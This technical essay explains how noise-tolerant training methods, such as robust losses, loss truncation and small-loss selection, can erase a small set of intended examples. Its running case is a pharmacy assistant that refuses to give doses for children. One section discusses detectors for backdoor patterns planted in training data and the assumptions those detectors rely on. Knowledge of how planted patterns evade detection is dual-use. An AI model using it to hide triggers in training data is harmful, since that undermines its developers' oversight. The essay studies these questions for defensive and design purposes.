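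The same formula applies to larger groups. If all 20 conversations about children contain refusals, the refusals' share is 1, and the correction leaves it at 1. If another 60 conversations about children state a dose instead, the refusals' share is 0.25. With an assumed error rate of 0.2, the correction lowers this to about 0.08 because it treats the minority as noise. If the learner does not treat conversations about children as a separate group, the correction applies to the refusals' share of the whole dataset and reduces it from 0.002 to zero.

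More appearances help in Liu's analysis because the errors are independent. But the 60 conversations that predate the company's rule are all wrong for the same reason, so collecting more of them would only strengthen the wrong majority.

### Patterns that someone put there on purpose

Computer security researchers face a related problem when they try to find patterns that an outsider has planted in a small part of a training set. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, no method can tell a planted pattern from a natural one. They support this claim with examples rather than a formal proof, showing that ordinary features can influence a model in the same way as planted ones.

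Every detector must therefore rely on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify several in existing methods. One is that planted examples lie apart from the others in the model's internal representation, and another is that they do not improve accuracy on the remaining data. Partition voting assumes that features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic for real datasets, citing Feldman's work on rare but useful examples.

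A set of constraint examples is also a planted pattern, since someone added it to change what the model does in certain situations. The pharmacy's refusals could easily satisfy the first two assumptions, because they may lie apart from the dosage answers and they don't improve answers about adults. A detector based on either assumption could flag them even when working correctly. An intended rule differs from an unwanted pattern in who added it and why, and the training pairs don't include that information.

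Khaddaj and his co-authors built a detector on the assumption that the planted pattern is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output changes when the training set contains one more example with that feature. If this assumption holds and their estimates of the model's behaviour are accurate enough, the ideal version of the method provably identifies the planted examples. But a rule with a clear cue and a consistent answer could also be strong in this sense, so making constraint examples easy to learn could make them easier for such a detector to flag.

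### When low loss does identify correct labels

In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, correctly labelled examples have lower losses than mislabelled ones. Loss-based filters rely on this difference.

Let T_ij be the probability that an example whose true answer is *i* has the recorded answer *j*. The proof assumes that this probability depends only on the true answer and that each diagonal entry T_ii is larger than every other entry in its row and column. Under these conditions, the network that minimizes the expected NLL gives answer *j* a probability of T_ij on every input whose true answer is *i*. An example with recorded answer *j* therefore has a loss of −ln T_jj if *j* is correct and −ln T_ij if the true answer is *i*. Since T_jj is larger than T_ij, correct examples have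 a lower loss than incorrect ones with the same recorded answer.

In the pharmacy's case, suppose the correct answer is a refusal for children and a dose for adults, but 2% of the answers of each kind have been mistakenly replaced with the other. The ideal network gives refusal a probability of 0.98 for a child and 0.02 for an adult. A correct refusal has a loss of 0.02 and a mistaken one has a loss of 3.9, so low loss separates them well.

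The theorem still holds if each of a real network's probabilities is within (T_jj − T_ij)/2 of the ideal network's, a margin of 0.48 in this example. To meet this condition, the network must already give refusal a probability above 0.5 for every child. The partly trained model in the original pharmacy example gave it 0.02. The guarantee therefore covers the rule only after the network has largely learned it.

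The theorem also covers only comparisons between examples with the same recorded answer. Gui and colleagues found that losses for different answers were not comparable, and they recommend ranking each class separately. This could help the pharmacy a great deal, because if all its errors are wrong doses, the 20 refusals would be ranked only against one another, and dropping the worst 3% of them would remove one at most. But language models write free text, so someone would first have to sort the answers into classes such as "refusal" and "dose".

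Gui and colleagues violated the condition on the diagonal entries by changing the labels of CIFAR-10 photographs so that half or more of the labels in some classes were wrong in the same way. Some wrong examples then had lower losses than correct ones. The condition also fails for the outvoted refusals, because 75% of the conversations about children record the wrong answer. The proof does not cover errors that depend on features of the input.

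A more recent analysis, *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), tracks the losses of a two-layer network through training. Each input contains a signal that determines the true label and a patch of irrelevant random values. Random errors flip fewer than half of the labels in each class. In the first stage, the network learns the signal, and its predictions match the recorded labels of all the correctly labelled examples and none of the mislabelled ones, so low loss identifies the correct labels. In the second stage, it fits some of the mislabelled examples by memorizing their random patches.

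This supports both stopping early and selecting examples by their loss, but only for data in which the same signal determines every correct answer, so any example that disagrees with the signal is an error. The model includes no rare group whose correct answers follow a different rule, so the proof does not show that a network would learn such a rule in the first stage.

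## How robust training removes the signal from an example

A network learns a rule only if examples of the rule change the network enough during training. Under the standard loss, examples cause the largest changes when the network gives their answers the lowest probability. Many noise-tolerant methods reverse this, so examples of a new rule have the least effect before the network has learned it.

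### A family of losses

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, joined two older losses into a family with one adjustable number, *a*:

L(p) = (1 − p^a) / a

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives the recorded answer. As *a* approaches 0, the formula approaches −ln *p*, the NLL. At *a* = 1 it becomes 1 − *p*. This is half the mean absolute error (MAE), which adds up the gaps between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models with the same family, applying it to each word fragment of an answer.

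A network computes a score called a logit for each possible answer and then converts the logits into probabilities. If *z* is the logit of the recorded answer, *p* changes with *z* at the rate p(1 − p), and the loss changes with *p* at the rate −p^(a−1). Multiplying the two gives

dL/dz = −p^a (1 − p)

Training moves *z* against this slope, so each example pulls the logit of its own answer upwards with strength p^a(1 − p). The factor 1 − p is the remaining error. The factor p^a weakens the pull of improbable answers, and under the NLL it is simply 1. (The NLL's slope with respect to *p* itself, 1/*p*, favours improbable answers much more strongly, but a low probability barely responds to a change in its logit.)

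Suppose a new refusal starts at a probability of 0.001, while a familiar answer already has 0.9.

| Loss | Pull at 0.001 | Pull at 0.9 | Time to rise from 0.001 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL (*a* → 0) | 0.999 | 0.100 | 7.9 |
| *a* = 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.095 | 64 |
| *a* = 0.7 | 0.0079 | 0.093 | 184 |
| *a* = 1 | 0.0010 | 0.090 | 1,013 |

Under the NLL, the refusal pulls ten times as hard as the familiar answer. At *a* = 1, it pulls about one-ninetieth as hard. At *a* = 0.7, the value Zhang and Sabuncu used in most of their experiments, it pulls about one-twelfth as hard.

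The last column comes from a model with a single logit, which rises continuously at a rate equal to the pull. This idealization of training is called gradient flow. The probability then grows at the rate p^(1+a)(1 − p)², and the time it needs is the integral of 1/(p^(1+a)(1 − p)²) from 0.001 to 0.5. For the NLL, the integral is the change in

ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p)

which is 7.9. For *a* = 1, it is the change in

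2 ln(p/(1 − p)) − 1/p + 1/(1 − p)

which is 1,013. Nearly all of that comes from the term 1/p, which is 1,000 at the start. About 905 of the 1,013 units pass before the probability reaches even 0.01, so a developer watching the refusals would see almost no progress for most of the run.

The gap widens as the starting probability falls. From 0.02, the probability in the original pharmacy example, the time is 4.9 under the NLL and 57 at *a* = 1. Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, proved a general version for gradient flow on one example, assuming that the gradient of the log-probability stays between fixed positive bounds. From a low starting probability p₀, the time grows like ln(1/p₀) under the NLL and like 1/p₀ at *a* = 1. Halving p₀ therefore adds a constant to the time under the NLL and doubles the time at *a* = 1.

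A higher learning rate, meaning larger training steps, does not restore the balance, because it multiplies every example's influence by the same factor. Adam, a common training algorithm, adjusts the step size for each parameter, but Lin and Ie point out that all the examples share that adjustment. They also show that a smaller *a* speeds up the learning of wrong labels in the same way as right ones. No setting of *a* favours an intended refusal over an error to which the model assigns the same probability.

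Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones, can have the same slow start. If only the recorded answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is *p*, so maximizing it is the same as minimizing 1 − *p*. In a maze task from *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that maximize expected reward did not learn reliably when the starting model rarely succeeded.

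### From delay to loss

The pull is above zero for every *a* in the family. If training continues long enough and nothing opposes the refusal, its probability will pass 0.5 even at *a* = 1. In practice, training is limited and other examples oppose the refusal.

Most training runs gradually shrink their steps towards zero, which limits how far a logit can move. In *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, Ou and Zhang (2023) found that this can stop a network from learning even when every label is correct. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a network trained with MAE fitted only about 10% of its training images, whereas one trained with NLL fitted nearly all of them. An untrained network gives each of the 100 answers a probability of around 0.01, so almost every example starts out surprising. Ou and Zhang showed that the pulls were too weak to improve the predictions much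 before the steps became negligible. Adapting the losses to the number of classes largely fixed the problem.

Rarity lengthens the delay further. In an average over the pharmacy's 10,000 conversations, the 20 refusals have a weight of 0.2%. Under plain gradient descent, a parameter that only the refusals affect moves 500 times more slowly than one that every conversation pushes equally strongly in the same direction. This slowdown also happens under the NLL, and a larger *a* multiplies the delay.

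Other examples can work against a rule because a network uses the same parameters for many inputs. Suppose the model gives the recorded dose a probability of 0.999 in each of the pharmacy's 9,780 ordinary conversations, and gives a refusal a probability of 0.001 in each conversation about a child. The ordinary conversations have a combined pull of about 9.8 towards stating a dose under either loss. The 20 refusals have a pull of 20 in the other direction under the NLL, but only 0.02 at *a* = 1. On parameters that affect both kinds of conversation equally, the pull towards refusing is at first the stronger one under the NLL, but about 490 times weaker than the pull towards stating a dose at *a* = 1. The model can still learn to refuse through parameters that mainly affect conversations about children, because the ordinary conversations have little pull on those.

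For outvoted examples, more training does not help. In the case where 60 dosage conversations about children outvote the 20 refusals, training settles at the refusal probability *p* where the two pulls balance:

20 p^a (1 − p) = 60 (1 − p)^a p

Solving this gives

p/(1 − p) = (20/60)^(1/(1−a))

The refusal probability is 0.25 under the NLL, 0.10 at *a* = 0.5 and 0.025 at *a* = 0.7. At *a* = 1, each conversation has the same pull on the model, whichever side it is on, so the majority wins and the probability falls to zero. Lin and Ie prove the same result for any number of answers. Under the robust loss, the minority response permanently loses most or all of the one-in-four chance it would have kept under the NLL.

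This suppression of minorities is also the reason for the loss's noise tolerance. At *a* = 1, the losses for all *c* possible answers always add up to c − 1. If labels are wrong with probability η and the errors fall evenly on the other answers, the expected loss is therefore

(1 − ηc/(c − 1)) × (loss on the correct label) + a constant

As long as η is below (c − 1)/c, the factor in front is positive, and the model that minimizes the loss on clean labels also minimizes it on noisy ones. Ghosh and colleagues proved this, and Zhang and Sabuncu later built their family of losses on it. The proof assumes that errors are spread evenly across the wrong labels and that the correct label is the most common one for each input. The outnumbered refusals violate both assumptions.

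### Thresholds on single word fragments

In a language model, a refusal may differ from an ordinary answer mainly in its first few fragments. Suppose the first fragment of the pharmacy's refusal has a probability of 0.001, but the later ones have 0.8 because a refusal is predictable once it has begun. At *a* = 1, the first fragment has a pull of 0.001 and each later one has a pull of 0.16. The model becomes better at finishing refusals but hardly more likely to start one. The average probability over the whole answer would still be high.

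A hard threshold removes even that small pull. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li and colleagues also tested a version of the NLL that ignores every fragment with a probability below 0.2. Zhang and Sabuncu had earlier proposed a truncated loss for classifiers, with a slope of zero at probabilities below 0.5. Early in training, that threshold would discard most of the examples, so they trained on all the data for the first 40 or 80 passes, depending on the dataset. After that, they chose again every ten passes which examples to keep.

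A threshold excludes training examples whose answers the model assigns a low probability. Each example stays excluded until something else raises its answer's probability above the threshold. If all 20 refusals are below the threshold, they cannot raise one another's probability. The model can still learn the rule if other training data teaches it to refuse in similar situations.

For outvoted examples, the result can depend on where training starts. With a threshold of 0.2, refusals that start with a probability of 0.3 stay in training, and their probability can settle at 0.25, where the NLL balances. If they start at 0.02, the threshold excludes them, so nothing offsets the 60 dosage conversations and the probability of refusal falls towards zero. The redescending estimator had two solutions in the cold-store example for a similar reason.

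The argument for thresholds is that improbable fragments are often not worth learning. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, note that an example may contain valuable information that the model lacks, or its answer may be unreliable and the model may rightly assign a higher probability to another. Ordinary fine-tuning corrects the model strongly in both cases. According to Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, weighting by probability has the opposite problem, because the correction vanishes as *p* approaches zero whether the label is bad or the model lacks the knowledge.

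### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, applied a cutoff to whole answers. Their procedure has three parts:

1. Train the model on all the data with the ordinary NLL. They call this a hot start.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples, and find the level that only a share *c* of them exceed.
3. Continue training, but set the loss of every example above that level to zero. Update the level after every 10,000 examples.

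They had good reason to distrust high losses. They checked 300 headlines from a dataset of news articles and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article's text. Learning to reproduce these headlines teaches a model to invent details. They had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, and more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained such facts.

The hot start largely determines whether the model learns a rare rule. Kang and Hashimoto included it because losses carry little information at the beginning of training, so an early cutoff would discard valid examples. They found that after a hot start, truncation mostly dropped invalid ones. In the single-logit model, 7.9 units of NLL training lower a refusal's loss from 6.9 to 0.69, which would put it safely below the cutoff. A rule taught by only 20 conversations may need a much longer hot start,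 which also gives the network more time to memorize errors.

The theory behind the method does not protect a rare rule. It bounds the total variation distance between the model's answers and those in the data, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. A model that is perfect on adults but always states a dose for children is at a distance of only 0.002 from the pharmacy's intended behaviour. With *c* = 0.03, Kang and Hashimoto's bound allows a distance of about 0.25 even if the model fits the remaining data perfectly.

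Truncation drops surprising examples, those whose loss exceeds a cutoff, no matter how many similar ones there are. An answer's loss is the sum of the losses of its fragments, so a long refusal is more likely than a short one to exceed the cutoff. Dropped examples can return if their losses fall, but truncation does nothing to lower them.

### Small-loss selection with two networks

Co-teaching (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks side by side. In each batch, the small group of examples that a network processes in one training step, each network selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on that selection. Both networks keep every example at first, but the share they drop rises steadily to the estimated noise rate over the first ten passes through the data.

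This schedule relies on networks learning common patterns before they memorize wrong labels. A single network that selects its own training data reinforces its own mistakes, so the method uses two. Networks with different random starting values make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's. This helps little with the pharmacy's refusals if both networks have learned from the same thousands of conversations to answer a dosage question with a dose. Both then give the refusals a high loss, and neither passes them to the other.

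Ranking within batches can still keep some refusals that ranking the whole dataset would drop. Suppose the pharmacy uses batches of 100 and drops the three worst conversations in each. A refusal with a loss of 3.9 stays in if at least three of the other 99 conversations contain errors with a loss of 4.6, which happens about 32% of the time. A filter that drops the worst 300 of all 10,000 would exclude it every time. The refusals therefore train at roughly a third of normal speed, a much smaller delay than at *a* = 1, and each one that stays in can lower the losses of the others. But if a refusal starts at a probability of 0.001, its loss of 6.9 puts it at the top of almost any batch, so the selection keeps excluding it.

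### Smoothing, stopping and clipping

Three other common techniques sound like the methods above but affect a constraint example quite differently.

In the earlier two-answer example, label smoothing lowered the target for a recorded refusal from 1 to 0.9. Xie and colleagues give the general rule for such targets: the pull on a logit is the target probability minus the model's probability. If the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.001, the pull is 0.899, only a tenth less than under the NLL. A familiar answer already at 0.9 has no pull. Smoothing therefore increases the relative influence of surprising examples, although the refusal takes 9.0 units of time to reach 0.5 instead of 7.9.

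The permanent effect of smoothing is to limit confidence equally on common and rare examples. In the two-answer case, the refusal's probability stops at 0.9. An assistant that always picks the most probable answer still refuses every time, but one that draws answers according to their probabilities would state a dose to one child in ten. Where refusals are outnumbered, smoothing raises their final probability from 0.25 to 0.30, which still leaves the majority answer more probable.

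Early stopping ends training before the network memorizes wrong labels. Zhang and Sabuncu found that, with the negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss, the average probability the network gave to wrong labels stayed low at first, then rose quickly as the network began to overfit. Stopping early mainly affects rare examples, which a network may also learn late. The finished model lacks any rule it had not yet learned from them, but the data is still there, so more training can recover it. When an example's label conflicts with those of most similar examples, the network follows the majority whether or not training stops early.

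Changes to the training schedule can have a similar effect. Ou and Zhang found that adjusting only the learning rate could make the NLL appear robust to noise and supposedly robust losses vulnerable to it. A model trained briefly with the plain NLL and a learning rate that decays quickly may therefore fail to learn a rare rule, even if its developer didn't choose a noise-tolerant method.

Gradient clipping limits the size of a training step. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, that determines the step. If the gradient for a batch is longer than a set limit, clipping scales it down to that limit. This doesn't change its direction, so a refusal example in the batch keeps its share of the step. Developers mainly use clipping to keep training stable, but it also seems like it should protect against wrong labels, since it limits how far any batch can move the model.

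In *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved that clipping does not in general protect against label noise. They studied linear classifiers trained on one example at a time, for which clipping is closely related to replacing the steep part of the loss curve with a straight line. This limits the influence of a badly fitted example, but the influence never fades, however low the probability the model gives its label. They showed that on some datasets that a linear classifier can classify perfectly, randomly flipping labels makes the best linear classifier under this loss no better than guessing. This is a worst-case result for simple models, so clipping may still help in some cases.

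Menon and colleagues also found a form of clipping that does limit the harm from label noise. It caps the loss's slope with respect to the probability, 1/*p*, before the conversion to logits. With a cap of 10, the pull of an answer whose probability is below 0.1 becomes 10*p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks toward zero as *p* does. This also slows learning. In the single-logit model, ordinary clipping with the pull capped at 0.5 takes 13.8 units of time to raise a refusal's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, less than twice as long as the NLL takes. The robust version with a cap of 10 takes 103 units.

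Both kinds of clipping act on surprising examples, and both only delay learning from an example that no other examples contradict. But only the kind that protects against noise nearly prevents the model from learning a new rule.

### The exclusion loop

Methods that drop high-loss examples can repeatedly exclude the examples that teach a rule. A filter excludes the pharmacy's refusals because their loss is high. The model then trains on the other conversations, which teach it to state doses, and its predictions for the refusals stay poor or get worse. Their loss is still high at the next ranking, so the filter excludes them again. Under a robust loss with *a* at or below 1, the refusals always keep a small influence on training, so they are never completely excluded.

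In *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out that an example may have a high loss during such training because its label is wrong or because it belongs to an under-represented group that the method has not yet selected. To tell these cases apart, their method ranks examples by average loss minus a bonus that is larger for those it has rarely selected. In a simplified version, the bonus might be 2/√n for an example selected *n* times. A refusal with an average loss of 3.9 and one selection then scores 1.9. It ranks ahead of an ordinary conversation with an average loss of 2.2 and 100 selections, which scores 2.0, because the method prefers lower scores.

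The bonus also brings errors back into training, but the effect can differ. Training on one refusal should make the other 19 more probable, so their losses should fall together. Training on a misplaced decimal point doesn't lower the losses on the other errors. This difference is the same evidence that distinguished 20 consistent departures from scattered mistakes, and training on the examples lets the network pick it up. Xia and colleagues keep the bonus small at first because repeated training can also make the network memorize wrong labels, but if the bonus is too small, the network never trains on the refusals.

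Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels*, let excluded examples return on a schedule. Their training alternates between a phase that drops examples above a loss threshold and a phase that includes everything but gives high losses less weight. One of their weighting formulas multiplies an example's gradient by

(1 + L) / (1 + L + L²/2)

where L is the example's NLL. A refusal with a loss of 3.9 keeps 39% of its pull in the second phase, and an error with a loss of 4.6 keeps 35%. That is far more than at *a* = 1, where a refusal at the same probability of 0.02 keeps 2%. The network may still forget during the first phase some of what it learned in the second.

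For language models, several methods use the way the model spreads its probability over all possible fragments. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps *a* close to 0 when the model is uncertain and moves it towards 1 when the model is confident. An improbable fragment therefore has nearly its full pull if the model's probability is spread out, but little if it is concentrated on another fragment. This makes sense for teaching new facts, but a constraint example often has to override a confident prediction. If the pharmacy's model gives a dose a probability of 0.98, this method would treat the refusal as a conflict and suppress it.

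*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes RankTuner, which does the reverse by giving extra weight to improbable fragments where the model is confident. Other methods in the survey keep the fragments with the highest loss. Both approaches would help a model learn the refusals, but they would also help a confident model learn a wrong dose. The survey concludes that probability or loss alone does not reliably separate difficult reasoning steps from noise.

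Xie and colleagues use information from outside the training example. When the recorded fragment is improbable, their method relies less on it and more on a mixture of the model's own predictions and those of a second, "teacher" model. If the teacher already refuses to state doses for children, this restores the signal that weighting by probability removes. If the teacher states a dose, its predictions add to the training signal against the example.

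## Experiments with classifiers

The calculations so far concern a handful of examples in simplified models. Results vary more in experiments on working classifiers. Some noise-tolerant methods eliminate nearly all accuracy on small groups, some reduce it only a little, and a few improve it.

The small groups in these experiments are branches of a decision tree, odd spellings, rare animals, minority populations or hospitals, so none of the experiments tests a deliberate rule.

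Accuracy on most of the test sets also gives every error equal weight. If a noise-tolerant method prevents 100 ordinary errors by the pharmacy's assistant but makes it state a dose in all 20 conversations about children, accuracy rises, but the assistant is worse if stating a dose for a child does more than five times the harm of an ordinary error.

### Small branches and stored exceptions

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of questions, and each path through them ends in an answer. Researchers call a path that covers only a few examples a small disjunct. Weiss and Hirsh (1998), in *The Problem with Noise and Small Disjuncts*, measured how many errors such paths cause. They used C4.5, a standard tree-building program, on 3,196 chess positions (won or not won) and 699 breast-cancer records (benign or malignant). They trained each tree on 200 random examples and tested it on the rest.

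On the chess data without added noise, paths that classified at most 40 test positions correctly covered 5% of the positions and produced half of the errors. Their error rate was 50%, compared with 5% for the whole tree. Weiss and Hirsh then replaced some labels at random. At 10% noise, paths of size 100 or less covered three times as many positions as before, because the tree had grown branches to fit the wrong labels.

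Pruning, which removes branches that have too little support, lowered the error rate on noisy data, most of all at noise levels between 10% and 20%. A cruder setting, which required at least 20 training examples per branch, helped at every noise level except zero and beat standard pruning at 30%. Under that setting, the pharmacy's 20 refusals would be just enough for a branch of their own.

Weiss and Hirsh could not tell how many valid exceptions the pruning had removed, because they had no correct description of either subject to compare the trees with. An earlier paper, *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* (Weiss, 1995), used artificial data, where the true exceptions are known. In that data too, noise combined with rare cases made the small disjuncts prone to error.

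*Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning* (Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel, 1999) gives nearly the opposite advice. Its experiments used a learner that stores every training example and gives a new input the answer of the most similar stored one. The four tasks were pronouncing letters, tagging words by part of speech, finding noun phrases, and deciding whether a phrase such as "with a fork" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. The datasets ranged from 24,000 to more than a million examples.

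Daelemans and his co-authors scored how exceptional each example was in two ways. Typicality is an example's average similarity to examples with the same answer, divided by its average similarity to those with other answers. Class prediction strength is the number of times an example is another's nearest neighbour and has the same answer, divided by the number of times it is another's nearest neighbour. They then deleted between 1% and 50% of the examples, starting from either end of each scale.

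None of the scores proved useful for removing noise. In the pronunciation task, deleting even 1% of the examples by any of the scores significantly lowered accuracy. In the tagging task, deleting the least typical 1% lowered accuracy, although the most typical 10% could be deleted without a significant drop. In the noun-phrase task, up to 30% of the examples could be deleted without a significant drop if the worst predictors were removed first.

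The tagging result is more striking because many of the least typical examples in that data were annotation errors, though others were evidently valid exceptions. Daelemans and colleagues attribute the result to exceptions that occur in small "pockets" of similar cases. In the pronunciation data, 60% of the examples had five or fewer neighbours with the same answer before the first neighbour with a different one, including 36% that had none.

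Letting several neighbours vote can override a small group of exceptional training examples. When the learner followed the majority of the five nearest neighbours instead of the single nearest, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 75.7% on phrase attachment and from 97.9% to 95.9% on tagging, but rose by 0.1 points on noun phrases. Pruning decision trees also had mixed effects. It lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on pronunciation, raised it by 0.05 points on tagging, and made no significant difference on phrase attachment.

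The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Weiss and Hirsh flipped labels at random, so the odd examples they added had nothing in common. They also used only 200 training examples, which gave real exceptions little chance to recur, as loan words and irregular spellings do. Deleting unusual examples helps when most are unrelated errors and hurts when they resemble one another, as the pharmacy's refusals do.

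### Rare animals with wrong labels

*Robust Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data via Fairness Regularizer* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several robust losses for training neural networks on CIFAR-100. The dataset's 100 classes fall into 20 broad categories of five. For example, "aquatic mammals" contains beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. The network had to name the broad category, and the 100 narrow classes served as the groups. The largest group had 100 times as many training photographs as the smallest, and 25.6% of the training labels were wrong. The test photographs had correct labels and came equally from every group.

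Label smoothing had almost zero accuracy on groups where plain NLL training scored below 50%, and it raised accuracy on the others. Peer loss, which subtracts a penalty computed on randomly mismatched photographs and labels, tended to lower accuracy on groups where plain NLL training did well. An earlier version of the study, *Fairness Improves Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data* (2023), found the same two patterns when 20% of the labels were wrong and each of the 100 classes was treated as a group.

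Chance may explain part of the peer-loss result, because groups that happen to do well in one training run tend to do less well in another, whichever loss function is used. This effect cannot explain the label-smoothing result, where the weak groups got weaker.

The earlier calculation, in which smoothing weakened a surprising example's pull by only a tenth, did not predict such a collapse. That calculation considered one correctly labelled example with nothing working against it. In the photograph experiment, the network trains on a few images of a rare animal along with thousands of others, many of them mislabelled, and the experiment does not isolate which of these differences matters. The result suggests that a method's effect on small groups should not be inferred from its formula alone.

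Wei and colleagues also retrained their networks without one small group at a time, this time on CIFAR-10. Removing a small group changed accuracy on the other groups more when the training labels were noisy than when they were clean. Small groups can therefore affect accuracy beyond their own test cases, although accuracy may also vary more from run to run when labels are noisy.

Their remedy is a fairness regularizer, a penalty for treating groups unequally. It adds this term to the loss:

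λ × Σᵢ |p̄ᵢ − p̄|

Here p̄ᵢ is the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels in group *i*, p̄ is the same average over all examples, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The method needs groups but not group labels. Wei and colleagues formed the groups either by clustering the photographs' features or by using a pretrained model to split the data in two, with one group about five times as large as the other.

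The table gives some of their results, as percentages of a class-balanced test set. "Even noise" spreads the errors equally over the wrong classes, while "skewed noise" favours common classes. Logit adjustment corrects for unequal class sizes.

| Data and noise | Largest to smallest class | Base method | Without penalty | Clusters | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% even | 100:1 | NLL | 36.4 | 45.6 | 46.3 |
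| CIFAR-100, 50% even | 100:1 | NLL | 4.8 | 15.4 | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% skewed | 10:1 | NLL | 46.0 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% even | 100:1 | Label smoothing | 65.7 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% even | 100:1 | Logit adjustment | 27.3 | 22.4 | 21.9 |

The penalty helped in most of the settings tested. The largest gain, from 42.1% to 59.0% accuracy, came with peer loss on CIFAR-10 at 20% even noise and a ratio of 100:1. With NLL training, the largest gain came in the CIFAR-100 setting where accuracy had been below 5%. On Clothing1M, a large set of clothing pictures with real labelling errors, the penalty raised the accuracy of NLL training only from 72.7% to 73.0%.

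In the pharmacy example, the penalty's effect would depend on how the conversations were grouped. If the 20 conversations about children formed their own group, their average would count as much in the penalty as the average of any larger group. With λ = 1, each of these conversations would have a weight of 1/20 in the penalty, compared with 1/10,000 in the NLL. But the penalty uses probabilities rather than logarithms, so its pull shrinks when the answer is improbable, as at *a* = 1 in the family of losses. It would pull ten times as hard as the NLL at a refusal probability of 0.02, but only half as hard at 0.001.

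If the data were split into two large groups, the refusals would be mixed in with thousands of other conversations. With many small groups, each training batch would have few examples from each group. Wei and colleagues trained on batches of 128, so with 100 clusters each batch held an average of 1.28 photographs per cluster. They suggest this is why clustering helped little on CIFAR-100. Only about one in four batches of that size would contain a conversation about a child.

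### Minorities inside a class

A small group can also be part of a common class, which is closer to the pharmacy's situation. *Learning with Noisy Labels over Imbalanced Subpopulations* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses two datasets of this kind. Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. In 95% of them the background matches the bird, so a network can do well by detecting water without using the bird. CelebA's task is to recognize hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and its training set has 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men.

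Chen and his co-authors flipped some training labels at random and compared three methods. The first was plain training. The second used the scoring step of DivideMix, which fits two bell curves to the examples' losses and treats examples under the higher-loss curve as probably mislabelled. The third, their own, judges a label by counting how many of the example's nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation share it, rather than by the loss. To make the comparison fair, they put DivideMix's scoring inside their own training procedure.

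The table shows accuracy on whichever group each method handled worst.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Plain training | Loss-based scoring | Neighbour-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 25% | 48.6 | 55.6 | 70.6 |
| Waterbirds, 30% | 53.0 | 54.7 | 69.3 |
| Waterbirds, 35% | 64.2 | 47.8 | 71.9 |
| Waterbirds, 40% | 48.3 | did not converge | 60.0 |
| CelebA, 15% | 34.4 | 28.3 | 36.7 |
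| CelebA, 20% | 28.9 | 28.9 | 34.4 |
| CelebA, 25% | 30.0 | 31.1 | 41.7 |
| CelebA, 30% | 20.0 | 20.6 | 28.3 |

On CelebA, all three methods averaged about 95% accuracy at every noise level. A developer who looked only at the average would see no difference between the methods and no sign that one group's accuracy was as low as 20%.

On the worst group, loss-based scoring did better than plain training in four settings, the same in one and worse in two. In an eighth setting, it failed to train. Chen and colleagues attribute its failures to treating small groups as noise, and they found that it was poor at telling wrong labels from right ones within those groups.

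The individual figures may be unreliable. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so the gap between 34.4% and 28.3% is 11 photographs. In Waterbirds, plain training did better on its worst group with 35% wrong labels than with 25%. At 35% noise, apparently the same loss-based setup scored 47.8% in this comparison and 26.8% in a separate test of the method's components. The advantage of the neighbour-based method is more credible because it appears in all eight settings.

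That method also mixes each recorded label with the model's own prediction, relying more on the prediction when the neighbours disagree with the label. It then trains only on the examples in each batch with the highest loss relative to these mixed labels, the reverse of small-loss selection. In the component test at 35% noise, switching to neighbour-based scores raised worst-group accuracy from 26.8% to 65.9%, and adding the focus on high-loss examples raised it to 71.9%.

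In the pharmacy example, the 20 refusals support one another only if the model treats conversations about children as neighbours. If it groups conversations by medicine, the method replaces most of each refusal with the model's own prediction. It would do the same if 60 older conversations about children outvoted the refusals.

### Private training

Differentially private training limits each example's contribution to an update by shortening its gradient separately, and adds random noise. Ordinary gradient clipping shortens the gradient of a whole batch, which does not change each example's share of it.

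Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured the effect on MNIST by cutting the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. They compared the 8s with the 2s, which networks seldom confuse with 8s.

| Training | Accuracy on 8 | Accuracy on 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clipping nor noise | 97% | 99% |
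| Clipping and noise (private training) | 77% | 98% |

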